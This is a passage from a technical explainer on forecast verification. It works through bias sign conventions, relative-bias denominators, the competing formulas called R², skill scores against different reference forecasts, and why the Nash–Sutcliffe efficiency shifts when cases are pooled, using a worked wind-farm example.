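A correction with the wrong sign doubles the bias, from 6.25 to 12.5 MW at a 250 MW farm. The RMSE rises by only 7 per cent, so an operator who monitors only the RMSE could easily attribute the increase to worse weather.

In the hydroGOF example the whole error is bias, so lowering every simulated value by 1 makes the simulation perfect. Raising every value by 1 instead doubles the percent bias to 36.4 per cent. Scaling in the wrong direction produces an even larger error. A hydrologist who reads −18.2 per cent as underestimation would conclude that the simulation contains only 81.8 per cent of the observed water and divide every value by 0.818. This would raise the simulated total from 65 to 79.4, which is 44.4 per cent above the observed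 total.

### What to divide by

A relative bias has a denominator as well as a sign, and the wind farm's bias of −2.5 gives several different percentages:

| Divide by | Calculation | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mean observation | −2.5 / 42.5 | −5.9% |
| Mean forecast | −2.5 / 40 | −6.3% |
| Installed capacity | −2.5 / 100 | −2.5% |
| Each hour's own observation, without hour 1 | Average of seven percentages | +18.5% |

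The last row has the opposite sign even though every error in it is forecast minus observation. In hours 2 and 4 the farm produced 5 and the forecast was 10, so each hour counts as +100 per cent. In hour 7 the forecast was 15 too low, but the output was 100, so the hour counts as only −15 per cent. Hour 1 has no percentage error because its output was zero. *Error measures* criticizes software that leaves such cases out, because the forecast still matters when the actual value is zero. Bounded quantities such as wind power, rainfall and river flow in dry regions are often at or near zero, so forecasters should divide the total error by the total observation instead of averaging separate percentages.

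Forecasters also disagree about the denominator of a percentage error. In Green and Tashman's second survey, 56 per cent of respondents divided the error by the actual value, 15 per cent by the forecast and 29 per cent by something else, according to Michael Gilliland's SAS blog post *The Argument for Max(Forecast,Actual)*. The survey was informal, so the shares are only a rough guide.

A farm's capacity is fixed, but its mean output depends on how windy the site and the period were. If a second farm had the same bias of −2.5 per cent of capacity but a mean output of 20 per cent of capacity, its bias relative to the mean observation would be −12.5 per cent, twice that of the first farm. Schreiber and colleagues divide by the maximum generation instead. If a farm's highest recorded output were 90 per cent of its capacity, a bias of −2.5 per cent would become −2.8 per cent.

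Relative humidity has the same ambiguity as percentages of capacity, because "a humidity bias of 5 per cent" could mean 5 percentage points or 5 per cent of the observed value.

#### Bias as a ratio

Some forecasters calculate bias by dividing the total forecast by the total observation. Gilliland does this in a comment under the SAS post, then expresses the result as a percentage above or below the observed total. Forecasts that total 1,050 against actual values of 1,000 have a bias of 5 per cent, and forecasts that total 975 have a bias of −2.5 per cent.

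For the wind farm, the ratio is 320 / 340 = 0.94. A ratio of 1 means no bias, so 0.94 means the forecasts were too low, even though the number is positive. Reversing the ratio gives 1.06. A reader who sees "bias 1.06" therefore needs to know which total is on top and whether the figure is a ratio at all, because it could be a mean error of 1.06 units.

### Quantities with a direction

For some quantities, the sign of the value indicates a direction. Heat can flow from the ground to the air or from the air to the ground, and a dataset may count either direction as positive. Suppose 100 watts per square metre flowed upwards and the forecast was 120. If upward is positive, forecast minus observation is 120 − 100 = +20. If downward is positive, it is −120 − (−100) = −20. The forecast flow was too strong in both cases.

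If the forecast and observation files treat opposite directions as positive, a forecast of 120 against an observed 100 would give an error of 120 − (−100) = 220, which someone would probably notice. The mistake is easier to miss when the flow is weak at night. A forecast of 5 against an observed 4 would give an error of 9 instead of 1, and 9 is a plausible error.

The same problem arises with wind, because its eastward and northward components can each be positive or negative. Suppose the wind blows at 10 metres per second, towards the east one day and towards the west the next, and the forecast gets both directions right but predicts a speed of 8 each day. The errors in the eastward component are 8 − 10 = −2 and −8 − (−10) = +2, which average to zero, although the forecast speed was 2 metres per second too low on both days.

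Rasp and colleagues found this bias in GraphCast's forecasts. Its winds became increasingly too weak as the lead time grew, but the eastward and northward components taken separately did not have the bias. They attributed it to training, because a model that learns to minimize the error of each component separately can do that well and still misrepresent how the components vary together. Pangu-Weather, an AI model trained on the same kind of data, did not have the bias. ECMWF requires a mean error for wind speed, which makes sense because checking only the components can miss such an error.

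### Errors that cancel

Positive and negative biases can also cancel in quantities that have no direction. The wind farm's overall bias of −2.5 combines +2.5 in the calm hours with −7.5 in the windy ones, so an operator who used it in calm weather would expect the forecasts to be too low when they were too high.

Signed errors can also cancel across locations. *HEAL-ViT* (2024), which describes an AI weather model, averages them over all times and all points on the globe, so a warm bias over one continent can offset a cold bias over another.

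Rasp and colleagues avoid this by averaging over time only, which gives a separate bias for each location. They then combine the locations into a root-mean-square bias (RMSB):

RMSB = √(average over locations of w·bias²)

where w is the latitude weight. Errors at one place can still cancel over the year, but errors in different places cannot. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) defines the same measure for NeuralGCM, which combines a physical simulation with machine learning. *GraphCast* (2022) uses it under the name "root-mean-square per-location mean bias error", and adds a correlation that shows whether two models tend to be biased in the same places.

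If the four calm hours came from one site and the four windy hours from another, the two locations would have biases of +2.5 and −7.5:

RMSB = √((6.25 + 56.25) / 2) = √31.25 = 5.59

This is more than twice the size of the overall bias. RMSB is never negative, so it measures how large the local biases are but not their direction. A reader needs the separate local biases, or a map of them, to see the direction. Rasp and colleagues provide such maps for four variables.

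#### Bias and chance

The average error over a short period can differ from zero by chance. Rasp and colleagues evaluated forecasts for 2020 and describe one year as a small sample for bias. Siberia had a persistent heat wave that year, and all the models tended to be too cold there because none fully predicted it. Another year might have shown a smaller bias in the same place. This problem especially affects root-mean-square bias (RMSB) because squaring makes every chance deviation positive, so even a forecast with no lasting bias anywhere would have an RMSB above zero.

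For a single series, *Error measures* suggests a tracking signal, which is the sum of the errors divided by the MAE. As a rule of thumb, values consistently outside ±4 are evidence of bias. The wind farm's signal is −20 / 10 = −2, so these eight hours are not enough to conclude that the forecaster tends to forecast too low. If the same pattern of errors continued for 24 hours, the sum would be −60, the MAE would still be 10, and the signal would be −6, which is outside the range.

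### Bias as a part of the squared error

The wind farm's MSE of 125 is the sum of the squared bias, 6.25, and the variance of the errors, 118.75. To see why this split works for any set of errors, write each error as the bias b plus a deviation d from it:

e = b + d

e² = b² + 2bd + d²

The deviations average to zero by definition, so the middle term disappears when all the squares are averaged. The average of d² is the variance of the errors, which leaves:

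MSE = bias² + variance of the errors

The deviations from −2.5 for the eight hours are +7.5, +7.5, −2.5, +7.5, +17.5, −12.5, −12.5 and −12.5. Their squares add up to 950 and average 118.75.

Hydrologists and soil scientists often call the RMSE that remains after correctly adjusting for bias, here 10.90, the unbiased RMSE, and hydroGOF (2026) lists it separately from the mean error and the percent bias. The name can be misleading because a forecast with a large bias can have a small unbiased RMSE.

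The variance can be split again by calm and windy hours. The two group biases, +2.5 and −7.5, each lie 5 from their average, which accounts for 25 of the 118.75. The remaining 93.75 is scatter within the groups:

125 = 6.25 + 25 + 93.75

The first two parts add up to 31.25, the square of the RMSB. An operator who lowered the forecasts by 2.5 in calm hours and raised them by 7.5 in windy ones would reduce the RMSE to √93.75 = 9.68, compared with 10.90 for a single correction for all hours. The gain would probably be smaller on new hours than on the ones used to calculate the corrections. The operator would also have to sort the hours by forecast output, because the observations arrive after the forecasts have to be corrected.

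The split also explains why a forecaster who minimizes RMSE can end up with a biased model. Moriasi and colleagues cite earlier work warning that calibrating on RMSE may give a small error variance but a significant bias. Suppose one model setting has a bias of −2.5 and an error variance of 118.75, while another has no bias and a variance of 130. The first has the lower RMSE, 11.18 against 11.40, although its forecasts are too low on average. Adding 2.5 to every forecast would remove this bias without changing the error variance. River modellers often can't make such a correction, because the model has to account for where the water comes from and where it goes. Physical limits can also make bias unavoidable.

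### What changes when the sign flips

Reversing the subtraction changes every error from e to −e. The bias changes sign, but the squared errors stay the same, so the MSE and RMSE do too. R² also stays the same, because its numerator is the sum of the squared errors and its denominator contains only observations. For the wind farm, the RMSE is 11.18 and R² is 0.921 in either order. Nie and colleagues subtract in opposite orders in their formulas for mean bias error and RMSE, which is harmless because the order doesn't affect the RMSE.

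It also means that a reader cannot use RMSE or R² to work out which convention a source followed, since the RMSE can be correct even when the bias has the wrong sign.

Swapping the forecasts and the observations themselves is a different mistake, and an easy one in software. The function in hydroGOF expects the simulated values first, while the one in *PBE function* lists the observed values first. If the wind farm's two columns changed places, the RMSE would still be 11.18, but R² would measure the errors against the spread of the forecasts:

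R² = 1 − 1,000 / 8,750 = 0.886

If R² differs from an earlier calculation but the RMSE is the same, that suggests someone has swapped the forecast and observation columns. The swap changes the size of the percent bias as well as its sign, because the denominator becomes the total forecast. In hydroGOF, the wind farm's −5.9 per cent would become +6.3 per cent.

### How to state a bias

The safest way to report a bias is to state its direction in words, as in "the forecasts were too low by 2.5 per cent of capacity on average". Tables and graphs have no room for such a sentence, so the formula should accompany them. Giving the mean forecast and the mean observation as well, here 40 and 42.5, lets readers check the sign and calculate whichever relative bias they prefer.

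The report should also say which cases the average includes. Nie and colleagues exclude night-time records from their solar data, for example. If a forecast is too high by 20 watts per square metre during twelve hours of daylight and correctly zero at night, its bias is +20 over the daylight hours and +10 over the whole day.

Anyone using unfamiliar software can check its sign convention by computing the bias for a forecast of 2 and an observation of 1. If the result is positive, a positive bias means the forecast was too high.

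A full statement for the wind farm might read: "Over eight hours, the forecasts averaged 40 per cent of installed capacity and the observed output averaged 42.5 per cent, so the forecasts were too low by 2.5 percentage points on average (bias, forecast minus observation, −2.5). They were too high by 2.5 points in the four calm hours and too low by 7.5 points in the four windy hours."

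## Which R² is being reported, and what is it compared with?

For the eight hours at the wind farm, R² is 0.921. The squared correlation between forecasts and observations, r², is 0.945, and some authors also call this R². Other formulas called R² compare the forecasts with different things, so readers can learn little from an R² without knowing which formula produced it.

### Why one name covers several formulas

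In *Cautionary Note about R²*, a paper from 1985, Tarald Kvålseth listed eight formulas that people were using for R² and added a ninth. The documentation of kvr2, a package that calculates all nine in the statistical language R, explains how they differ. Here are five of them, applied to the wind farm:

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − Σ(o − f)² / Σ(o − ō)² | 1 − 1,000 / 12,700 | 0.921 |
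| Σ(f − ō)² / Σ(o − ō)² | 8,800 / 12,700 | 0.693 |
| Squared correlation, r² | 10,250² / (12,700 × 8,750) | 0.945 |
| 1 − Σ(o − f)² / Σo² | 1 − 1,000 / 27,150 | 0.963 |
| 1 − (median of \|o − f\| / median of \|o − ō\|)² | 1 − (10 / 37.5)² | 0.929 |

Kvålseth recommended the formula in the top row for general use. Kvålseth also proposed the one based on medians, and a few very large errors have little effect on it.

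The first three formulas agree in the situation that R² was made for. A statistician fits a straight line with an intercept by least squares, which makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible, and then scores the line on the same data. Gundersen, in *Coefficient of Determination*, shows why they agree. For any forecasts, the total variation of the observations splits into three parts:

Σ(o − ō)² = Σ(f − ō)² + Σ(o − f)² + 2Σ(f − ō)(o − f)

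Least squares makes the last part zero, because if the errors were still linked to the fitted values, a different line would fit better. The total is then the sum of the part the line explains and the part it does not, so "the share explained" has only one possible value. The wind-farm forecaster did not fit the forecasts to the output, and the split for those forecasts is 12,700 = 8,800 + 1,000 + 2,900.

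The least-squares line through the eight pairs of forecasts and observations is 1.171f − 4.36. Its squared errors add up to 693, and all three formulas give 0.945. The formulas would no longer agree once the forecaster used the line on new hours. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, makes the same point about regression models that predict cases left out of the fit, for which the equality of r² and R² "does not survive out of sample".

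When a model has no intercept, the formulas give different values even on the data used to fit it. For a line that Kvålseth forced through zero, the second formula gives 1.084, which would mean the line explained 108 per cent of the variation. In another example in kvr2, ten observations fall from 180 to 145 while the predictor rises from 110 to 200. A line through zero can only rise here, so it gets the direction wrong, and its R² measured from the mean is −8.22. R's standard regression summary measures variation from zero when a model has no intercept, and it gives 0.930 for the same line. The squared correlation is also high, at 0.898, because squaring removes the correlation's minus sign.

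One formula can also have several names. Hydrologists call the first formula the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Space physicists have called it "prediction efficiency", according to *Forecasting megaelectron-volt electron flux in the Earth's outer radiation belt* (2026), which calculates it on the logarithms of the electron counts because they vary by orders of magnitude. An R² on logarithms measures errors as ratios, so forecasting 2 instead of 1 counts as much as forecasting 2,000 instead of 1,000.

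### What squared correlation leaves out

The squared correlation is 1 whenever the forecasts and observations lie on a sloping straight line, whichever line that is. R² is 1 only when the forecasts equal the observations. Three made-up forecasts for the wind farm, including the half-size one mentioned earlier, show the difference:

| Forecast for each hour | Bias | r² | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed output plus 20 | +20 | 1 | 0.75 |
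| Half the observed output | −21.25 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 100 minus the observed output | +15 | 1 | −3.14 |

The forecast that is always 20 points too high has a perfect r², even though it predicts 110 and 120 per cent of capacity in hours 6 and 7, which no wind farm can produce. The forecast that predicts full output in a calm and nothing in a strong wind also has a perfect r².

Readers can often check whether a published R² is really r². A negative value cannot be a squared correlation. If the source gives the RMSE and the standard deviation of the observations for the same cases, R² must equal 1 − (RMSE / standard deviation)². For the wind farm, that is 1 − (11.18 / 39.84)² = 0.921, so a reported 0.945 could not be R².

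### Murphy's breakdown

The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out exactly how far R² falls below r². The starting point is the split of the MSE into the squared bias and the variance of the errors. Write s_f and s_o for the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations. Then:

Variance of the errors = s_f² + s_o² − 2·r·s_f·s_o

Adding the squared bias gives the MSE. Dividing by s_o², subtracting the result from 1 and completing the square gives the formula that climpred, a Python package for checking climate predictions, uses for what it calls Murphy's skill score:

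R² = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − (bias/s_o)²

At the wind farm r is 0.972, s_f is 33.07, s_o is 39.84 and the bias is −2.5, so:

R² = 0.945 − 0.020 − 0.004 = 0.921

The 0.020 is the penalty for forecasts that varied by the wrong amount. They ranged only from 5 to 85, while the output ranged from 0 to 100. The 0.004 is the penalty for forecasts that were too low on average.

The variability penalty is zero when s_f/s_o equals r, so unless the correlation is perfect, R² is highest when the forecasts vary less than the observations. If unbiased forecasts vary as much as the observations, the formula reduces to R² = 2r − 1. Such forecasts need a correlation above about 0.5 to beat the climatological average, as WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* notes for forecasts from one month to two years ahead. At a correlation of 0.5, r² is 0.25, which looks like modest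 skill, but R² is zero.

The least-squares line from earlier removes both penalties. Multiplying each forecast by 1.171 and subtracting 4.36 raises R² to 0.945 and lowers the RMSE from 11.18 to 9.31. The squared correlation is therefore the R² the forecasts would reach after the best straight-line correction. As with the corrections for bias, the gain would probably be smaller on new hours.

Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, build a score for solar forecasts on this idea. Among day-ahead forecasts from 32,400 variants of a solar power model, they compared the variant with the lowest RMSE and the one with the lowest MAE. The variants' actual skill, measured by RMSE, was 36.1 and 33.7 per cent, while their potential skill, based on correlation, was nearly equal at 36.4 and 36.1 per cent. The potential score helps researchers judge which method could perform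 better after correction. Mayer and Yang warn that heavily biased forecasts can also get a high potential score, so a grid operator who will use the forecasts uncorrected needs the actual score.

### R² as a skill score

A skill score expresses how much better a forecast is than a simple reference forecast. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general definition:

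Skill = (A_f − A_r) / (A_p − A_r)

Here A is any measure of accuracy, calculated for the forecast (f), the reference (r) and a perfect forecast (p). A perfect forecast has an MSE of zero, so with MSE the formula becomes one minus the ratio of the forecast's MSE to the reference's MSE. If the reference is the mean of the observations, repeated for every hour, the skill score is R². Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, describe the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency in the same way. If every observation in a series is the same, as in a week without wind or a dry riverbed, the reference has no error and the formula divides by zero, so R² is undefined and they exclude the series.

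Some authors use RMSE instead of MSE in the skill score, which gives a lower number for any forecast that beats its reference. WMO's conversion, 1 − √(1 − skill), turns the wind farm's 0.921 into 0.719. A reader comparing a "skill of 0.72" with a "skill of 0.92" should first check whether both use the same error measure.

#### Zero and negative values

A forecast can have an R² of about zero even if it is far from constant. Suppose a forecaster gets six of the eight hours exactly right, but predicts 80 in hour 1, when the output was 0, and 20 in hour 7, when it was 100. The squared errors total 12,800 and R² is −0.01. Forecasting 42.5 for every hour scores slightly better, although it is never within 7 points of the actual output.

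Negative skill shows that a forecast, used as it stands, is worse than the reference, but the forecast can still contain useful information. At the wind farm, a forecast that is always 50 points too high has an R² of −0.57, and subtracting 50 makes it perfect. *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (2026), which uses the last observed value as its reference, therefore goes too far when it says that a model with negative skill adds no information.

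#### A reference nobody had in advance

The mean of the eight hours was 42.5, and nobody could have known that until the eighth hour was over. The reference in R² is therefore a forecast that no one could have issued. It is also the best possible constant, because for any other constant c:

Σ(o − c)² = Σ(o − ō)² + n(ō − c)²

A forecast of the mean therefore scores below zero if it leaves out the hour being predicted. When each hour is predicted with the average of the other seven, its error is 8/7 times its deviation from the overall mean, so R² is 1 − (8/7)² = −0.31. With 100 cases, R² is only −0.02.

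WMO's rules for long-range forecasts remove the handicap by leaving the year being predicted out of the climatological average. Leaving each hour out of the average used to predict it raises the wind farm's score from 0.921 to 0.940.

Real models similarly lose accuracy with every quantity they have to estimate. By Tipton's formula, a least-squares model with ten well-balanced predictors and 100 cases can be expected to have a positive R² on left-out cases only if the predictors truly explain at least about 12 per cent of the variation. A negative value may therefore result from too little data rather than useless predictors.

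### The alternatives to the test mean

The same wind-farm forecasts get very different scores against different references:

| Reference forecast | Its squared errors | Skill of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the eight hours, 42.5 | 12,700 | 0.921 |
| Mean of earlier data, here assumed to be 30 | 13,950 | 0.928 |
| Zero in every hour | 27,150 | 0.963 |
| The previous hour's output (hours 2 to 8 only) | 4,200 | 0.768 |
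| 5 in calm hours and 80 in windy ones | 1,450 | 0.310 |

#### The training mean

Forecasters could have used the mean of earlier data, often called the training mean because modellers fit, or train, their models on those data. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines R² for new cases by comparing the model with this mean. Finance researchers make a similar comparison. For example, *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) compares forecasts of investment returns with the historical average return.

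The training mean is a weak reference for a quantity that is growing or shrinking. *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric*, a post on the forecasting blog Minimize Regret, forecasts the last twelve months of a series of monthly airline passenger numbers. Traffic had grown for years, so the training mean is far too low, and its R² against the mean of those twelve months is −8.24. Repeating the value from the same month a year earlier gives 0.54. With the training mean as the reference, the same forecast would score 1 − 0.46/9.24 = 0.95. Either value could be reported as an "out-of-sample R²".

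#### Zero

The trading firm Jane Street ran a forecasting competition scored by a weighted R² measured from zero. A zero baseline suits financial returns, which are so hard to predict that zero is a good forecast, but it does not suit most bounded quantities. If relative humidity averages 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, forecasting 70 every day gives an R² of 0 measured from the mean, but 1 − 10²/(70² + 10²) = 0.98 measured from zero.

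#### Persistence

A persistence forecast repeats the last observed value. If the mean and variance of the series are stable, this forecast is unbiased and varies as much as the observations. Murphy's decomposition then gives R² = 2γ − 1, where γ is the correlation between observations one lead time apart. At short lead times, γ = 0.95 is plausible for many quantities, which gives persistence an R² of 0.90.

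*Transferable Dual-Stream Representations for Mesoscale-Preserving Sea Surface Temperature Downscaling* (2026) points out that a model can have an excellent RMSE just by reproducing yesterday's map, because sea-surface temperature changes so little from day to day. *Persistence Floors* (2026), which studies AI models that predict the next frames of a scene, recommends printing the score of persistence (copying the last observation) beside every model's score at every lead time, because the persistence score at one lead time cannot be inferred from the score at another.

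When γ is below 0.5, persistence is worse than the mean. A forecaster can do better than both by moving the last observation part of the way towards the mean, keeping a fraction γ of its distance from it. This combination has an R² of γ², which is never lower than 2γ − 1 or zero:

| Correlation over one lead time (γ) | R² of persistence | R² of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
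| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

*Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* noted in 1992 that meteorologists had known of this advantage for more than thirty years and had made little use of it. Solar forecasters have since adopted the combination as their standard reference, according to Mayer and Yang. WMO calls it damped persistence and allows it as a second reference for some long-range forecasts. It advises against using ordinary persistence for those forecasts because ordinary persistence is too easy to beat.

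The strictest sensible reference is the most accurate simple forecast the user could have made without the model. For output ten minutes ahead, that is usually some form of persistence, and for output next week, it is usually an average for the season and time of day.

#### Limits of skill scores in general

Wheatcroft objects that a perfect forecast is unattainable when the weather is chaotic and measurements are imperfect, so a skill of 0.8 may be close to the best possible. Wheatcroft also shows that skill scores are biased in small samples. If two forecasts are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected skill of one over the other is −2/(N − 2) for N cases, which is −0.02 for 100 cases and −0.33 for eight. Errors in neighbouring hours are usually similar, so a week of hourly data behaves like a sample much smaller than 168.

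Wheatcroft's alternative is the difference between the two scores, which does not have this bias. For the wind farm, the forecast's MSE is 125 and the mean's is 1,587.5, a difference of 1,462.5. This difference has the same unit as the MSE, so it is less useful for comparing wind power with humidity. Reporting both MSEs beside the skill score lets the reader use either measure.

### Daily and yearly cycles

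The last row of the table of references has the lowest skill, 0.310. Suppose the farm is on a coast where a sea breeze makes every night calm and every afternoon windy. Someone who knows only the time of day could forecast 5 at night and 80 in the afternoon, the averages of the two groups. This forecast has an R² of 0.886, compared with 0.921 for the actual forecasts, so nearly all of their R² comes from the daily pattern. The actual forecasts remove 31 per cent of the squared error left by the time-of-day forecast. The averages of 5 and 80 come from the same eight hours being forecast, so a forecaster working from past records would score somewhat below 0.886.

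The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation comes from the cycle. If the cycle has variance C and the departures from it have variance D, a forecast of the cycle alone has an R² of C / (C + D). Suppose relative humidity swings smoothly between 80 per cent before dawn and 40 per cent in the afternoon, with departures whose standard deviation is 7 points. The cycle's variance is 200 and the departures' variance is 49, so forecasting the cycle alone gives an R² of 0.80.

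A forecast can be worse than the cycle alone and still have a respectable R². Suppose a model adds its own departures to the cycle, as large as the real ones but uncorrelated with them. Its error variance is 98, twice that of the cycle alone, but its R² is 0.61. Its skill measured against the cycle is −1.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, found the same effect across places. They imagined two islands, one warmer than the other, where forecasting the weather is impossible. On each island, both the temperature and the forecasts for it are random draws from the local climate. They pooled 40,000 simulated days from each island and calculated three common scores for yes-or-no events. All three should have shown no skill, but they rose as the difference between the two climates grew.

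Hamill and Juras did not test R², but it can be calculated for their example. If the standard deviation on each island is 1 degree and the island means are +3 and −3 degrees, the random forecasts have an MSE of 2 and the pooled observations have a variance of 10. The same forecasts then have an R² of 0.80 for the two islands together and −1 for each island separately. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate on its own.

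For a seasonal quantity, the forecaster can instead keep the data together and replace the overall mean with the average for each hour and month. Tyralis and Papacharalampous cite seasonal versions of the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency that date back to 1978.

### Is R² more informative than RMSE?

In the 2021 paper *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, Chicco, Warrens and Jurman argue that researchers in every field should make R² their standard measure for regression. Their main reason is that RMSE and MAE have no upper limit. An RMSE of 0.7 could come from an excellent model or a terrible one, depending on how much the data vary. They write that an R² of 0.8 clearly indicates very good performance whatever the range and distribution of the values. R² also allows comparisons between studies that use different scales, such as one that rates depression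 from 0 to 10 and another that rates it from 0 to 100.

R², MSE and RMSE always rank models in the same order on the same data, because the denominator of R² is then fixed. A forecaster choosing between two models for one wind farm therefore learns nothing extra from R². It is more useful when someone reads a single score without knowing the data, or compares forecasts of quantities in different units.

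The argument that RMSE has no upper limit is weaker for bounded quantities. If forecasts and observations stay between 0 and 100 per cent of capacity, so does the RMSE, and a reader can see that an RMSE of 11.18 is small and one of 60 would be very poor. The claim that an R² of 0.8 is good whatever the distribution is wrong for forecasts, since copying an earlier observation, repeating a daily cycle or having two separate clusters of random points can produce that value. R² corrects for how much a quantity varies but not for how easy that variation is to predict.

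Treating 0 to 1 as the meaningful range of R² loses information about forecasts, although Chicco and colleagues say it loses nothing. The airline example's −8.24 shows that the training mean was badly out of date, which a score cut off at zero would hide. *Persistence Floors* recommends reporting negative skill in full.

Warnings about R² in weather forecasting are older. *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance* (Murphy, 1995) concluded that these coefficients alone are not an adequate basis for firm conclusions about how good a forecast is or which of two is better. Murphy's coefficient of determination comes from a regression of forecasts on observations, where it equals the squared correlation. Chicco and colleagues recommend one minus the ratio of the sums of squares, which does penalize bias and wrong variability, so the two papers are largely about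 different numbers. Murphy's warning applies in full to r², as the plus-20 and half-size forecasts show. WMO's verification guide also treats association, which correlation measures, as only one of nine aspects of forecast quality.

One complaint about R², made in a blog post from Unidata, a US programme that provides data and software to Earth scientists, is that it gives no information about the slope of the relationship. This, too, is true only of r², because a wrong slope lowers R².

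Murphy also discussed the weakness of judging forecasts by any single number, which applies to R² too. The forecast that is always 20 points too high has an R² of 0.75. An unbiased forecast scores about the same if its correlation with the observations is 0.87 and its standard deviation is 0.87 times theirs. An operator can correct the first forecast by subtracting 20, but no straight-line correction would improve the second.

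## Why does R² change when the same forecasts are split or combined?

The wind-farm forecasts have an R² of 0.921 over all eight hours, but only 0.36 over the four windy hours and −1 over the four calm hours. R² differs even though the individual forecasts and observations do not change.

| Hours | Mean output | Sum of squared errors | Sum of squared distances from the mean | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
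| Calm | 5 | 100 | 50 | 1 − 100 / 50 = −1 |
| Windy | 80 | 900 | 1,400 | 1 − 900 / 1,400 = 0.36 |
| All eight | 42.5 | 1,000 | 12,700 | 1 − 1,000 / 12,700 = 0.921 |

The squared errors of the two halves, 100 and 900, add up to the 1,000 for all eight hours. The squared distances in the next column total 1,450 for the two halves (50 and 1,400) but 12,700 for the eight hours together.

R² changes because it compares the forecasts with a reference forecast, which is the mean of whichever hours are being scored. In the calm hours the reference is 5, which is never more than 5 points wrong and is very hard to beat. When the calm and windy hours are combined, the reference is 42.5, which is on average 37.5 points too high in the calm hours and 37.5 too low in the windy ones. The same forecasts get a higher R² because this reference is much worse.

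### The gap between the two means

The missing 11,250 has an exact formula. For two groups of n cases each, Chen (2026), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between RMSE and NSE Across Evaluation Scenarios*, shows that

S(all) = S(1) + S(2) + (n/2)·(ō₁ − ō₂)²

where S is a sum of squared distances from the mean, and ō₁ and ō₂ are the two group means. For the wind farm:

12,700 = 50 + 1,400 + 2 × 75²

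The proof uses the same algebra that splits the MSE into squared bias and variance, applied to each group's distances from the overall mean. If the groups have different sizes, n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) replaces n/2.

The gap between the calm and windy averages therefore supplies 89 per cent of the variation in the denominator. A wider gap raises the overall R² even if the forecaster does nothing differently. Suppose the windy hours had been less windy, with both output and forecast lower by the same amount in each of them. Every error would be the same as before, and so would the R² of each half:

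| Gap between the means | S(all) | R² of the halves | R² of all eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,700 | −1 and 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 6,450 | −1 and 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 75 (the actual gap) | 12,700 | −1 and 0.36 | 0.92 |

If there were no gap, R² would be 0.31, the average of −1 and 0.36 weighted by 50 and 1,400. This farm could not have a zero gap without negative output.

The size of the effect depends on how the hours are split. Splitting them into odd-numbered and even-numbered hours gives group means of 40 and 45 and R² values of 0.919 and 0.922, almost the same as the overall 0.921. Random splits behave like this, as long as the groups are large enough to have similar means. The splits that interest forecasters most, by season, weather, size of flow or location, usually change R² more.

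### The divide and measure nonconformity

Hydrologists, who call R² the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, also encounter this problem. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) begins with a hydrologist whose river model scores 0.77 over a limited period and 0.75 on a large flood that follows. The combined score is 0.80, although the hydrologist would expect about 0.76.

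As far as Klotz and colleagues could tell, nobody had documented this behaviour of the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency before. Hamill and Juras described a similar effect in meteorology, using two imaginary islands where random forecasts seem skilful when data from both islands are pooled.

#### Why the whole cannot score below its worst part

The overall score can be higher than the score of every part, but it can never be lower than the lowest of them. Klotz (2024) proves this lower limit in the supplement to *The divide and measure nonconformity*, first for two parts and then by adding further parts one at a time. A short proof covers any number of parts at once.

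Let m be the lowest R² among the parts. The sum of squared errors in each part is then at most (1 − m) times that part's S, so the total squared error is at most (1 − m) times the sum of the separate S values. The overall S is at least as large as that sum, because the term for the gap between the means cannot be negative. The total squared error is therefore at most (1 − m) times the overall S, so the overall R² is at least m.

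If the overall R² is low, at least one part must have an R² that is as low or lower. But the parts' R² values set no upper limit on the overall R², which can be anything up to 1, so a high overall R² doesn't prove that any part has a high one. The wind farm's 0.921 is possible even if its calm-hour forecasts are worse than a constant forecast.

#### The experiment on one river

Klotz and colleagues built artificial simulations for a single gauge, Priest Brook near Winchendon, to see how large the effect can be. They copied the observed flows, added noise, and set any negative flows to zero. Then they adjusted the simulated values step by step until the low flows and the high flows each had a chosen Nash–Sutcliffe score. They held the low-flow score at 0.5 and varied both the high-flow score and the share of days counted as low flow between 0.1 and 0.9.

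The overall score was often higher than the scores of both parts and never lower than both. The gap tended to be largest when the two parts had equal scores, and it peaked when 90 per cent of the days counted as low flow. The other 10 per cent were then the floods, whose mean flow is furthest from the mean of the rest.

If both parts have an R² of q, and the difference between their means accounts for a share g of the overall variation, the overall R² is higher than q by (1 − q)·g. For a given g, combining the parts therefore raises R² more when q is lower. When g is one half, two parts with an R² of 0.25 combine to give 0.625, two with 0.5 give 0.75, and two with 0.75 give 0.875. Repeating the experiment with the low-flow score at 0.25 and at 0.75 gave the same ordering.

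#### Correlation has no limit in either direction

Klotz and colleagues describe the effect as a special case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups weakens, removes or reverses a relationship found within them. They illustrate it with students in several exam classes. Within each class, students who prepared for longer got better grades, but when all the classes were combined, longer preparation was associated with worse grades.

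The correlation between forecasts and observations can reverse in the same way, so unlike R², it can be lower overall than in every group. Suppose the wind-farm forecasts were 60 points too high in every calm hour and 50 points too low in every windy one. The correlation would be exactly 1 in the calm hours and in the windy hours, but −0.54 over all eight hours. With the actual forecasts it rises instead, from 0 in the calm hours and 0.81 in the windy ones to 0.97 overall.

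### Why RMSE does not behave like this

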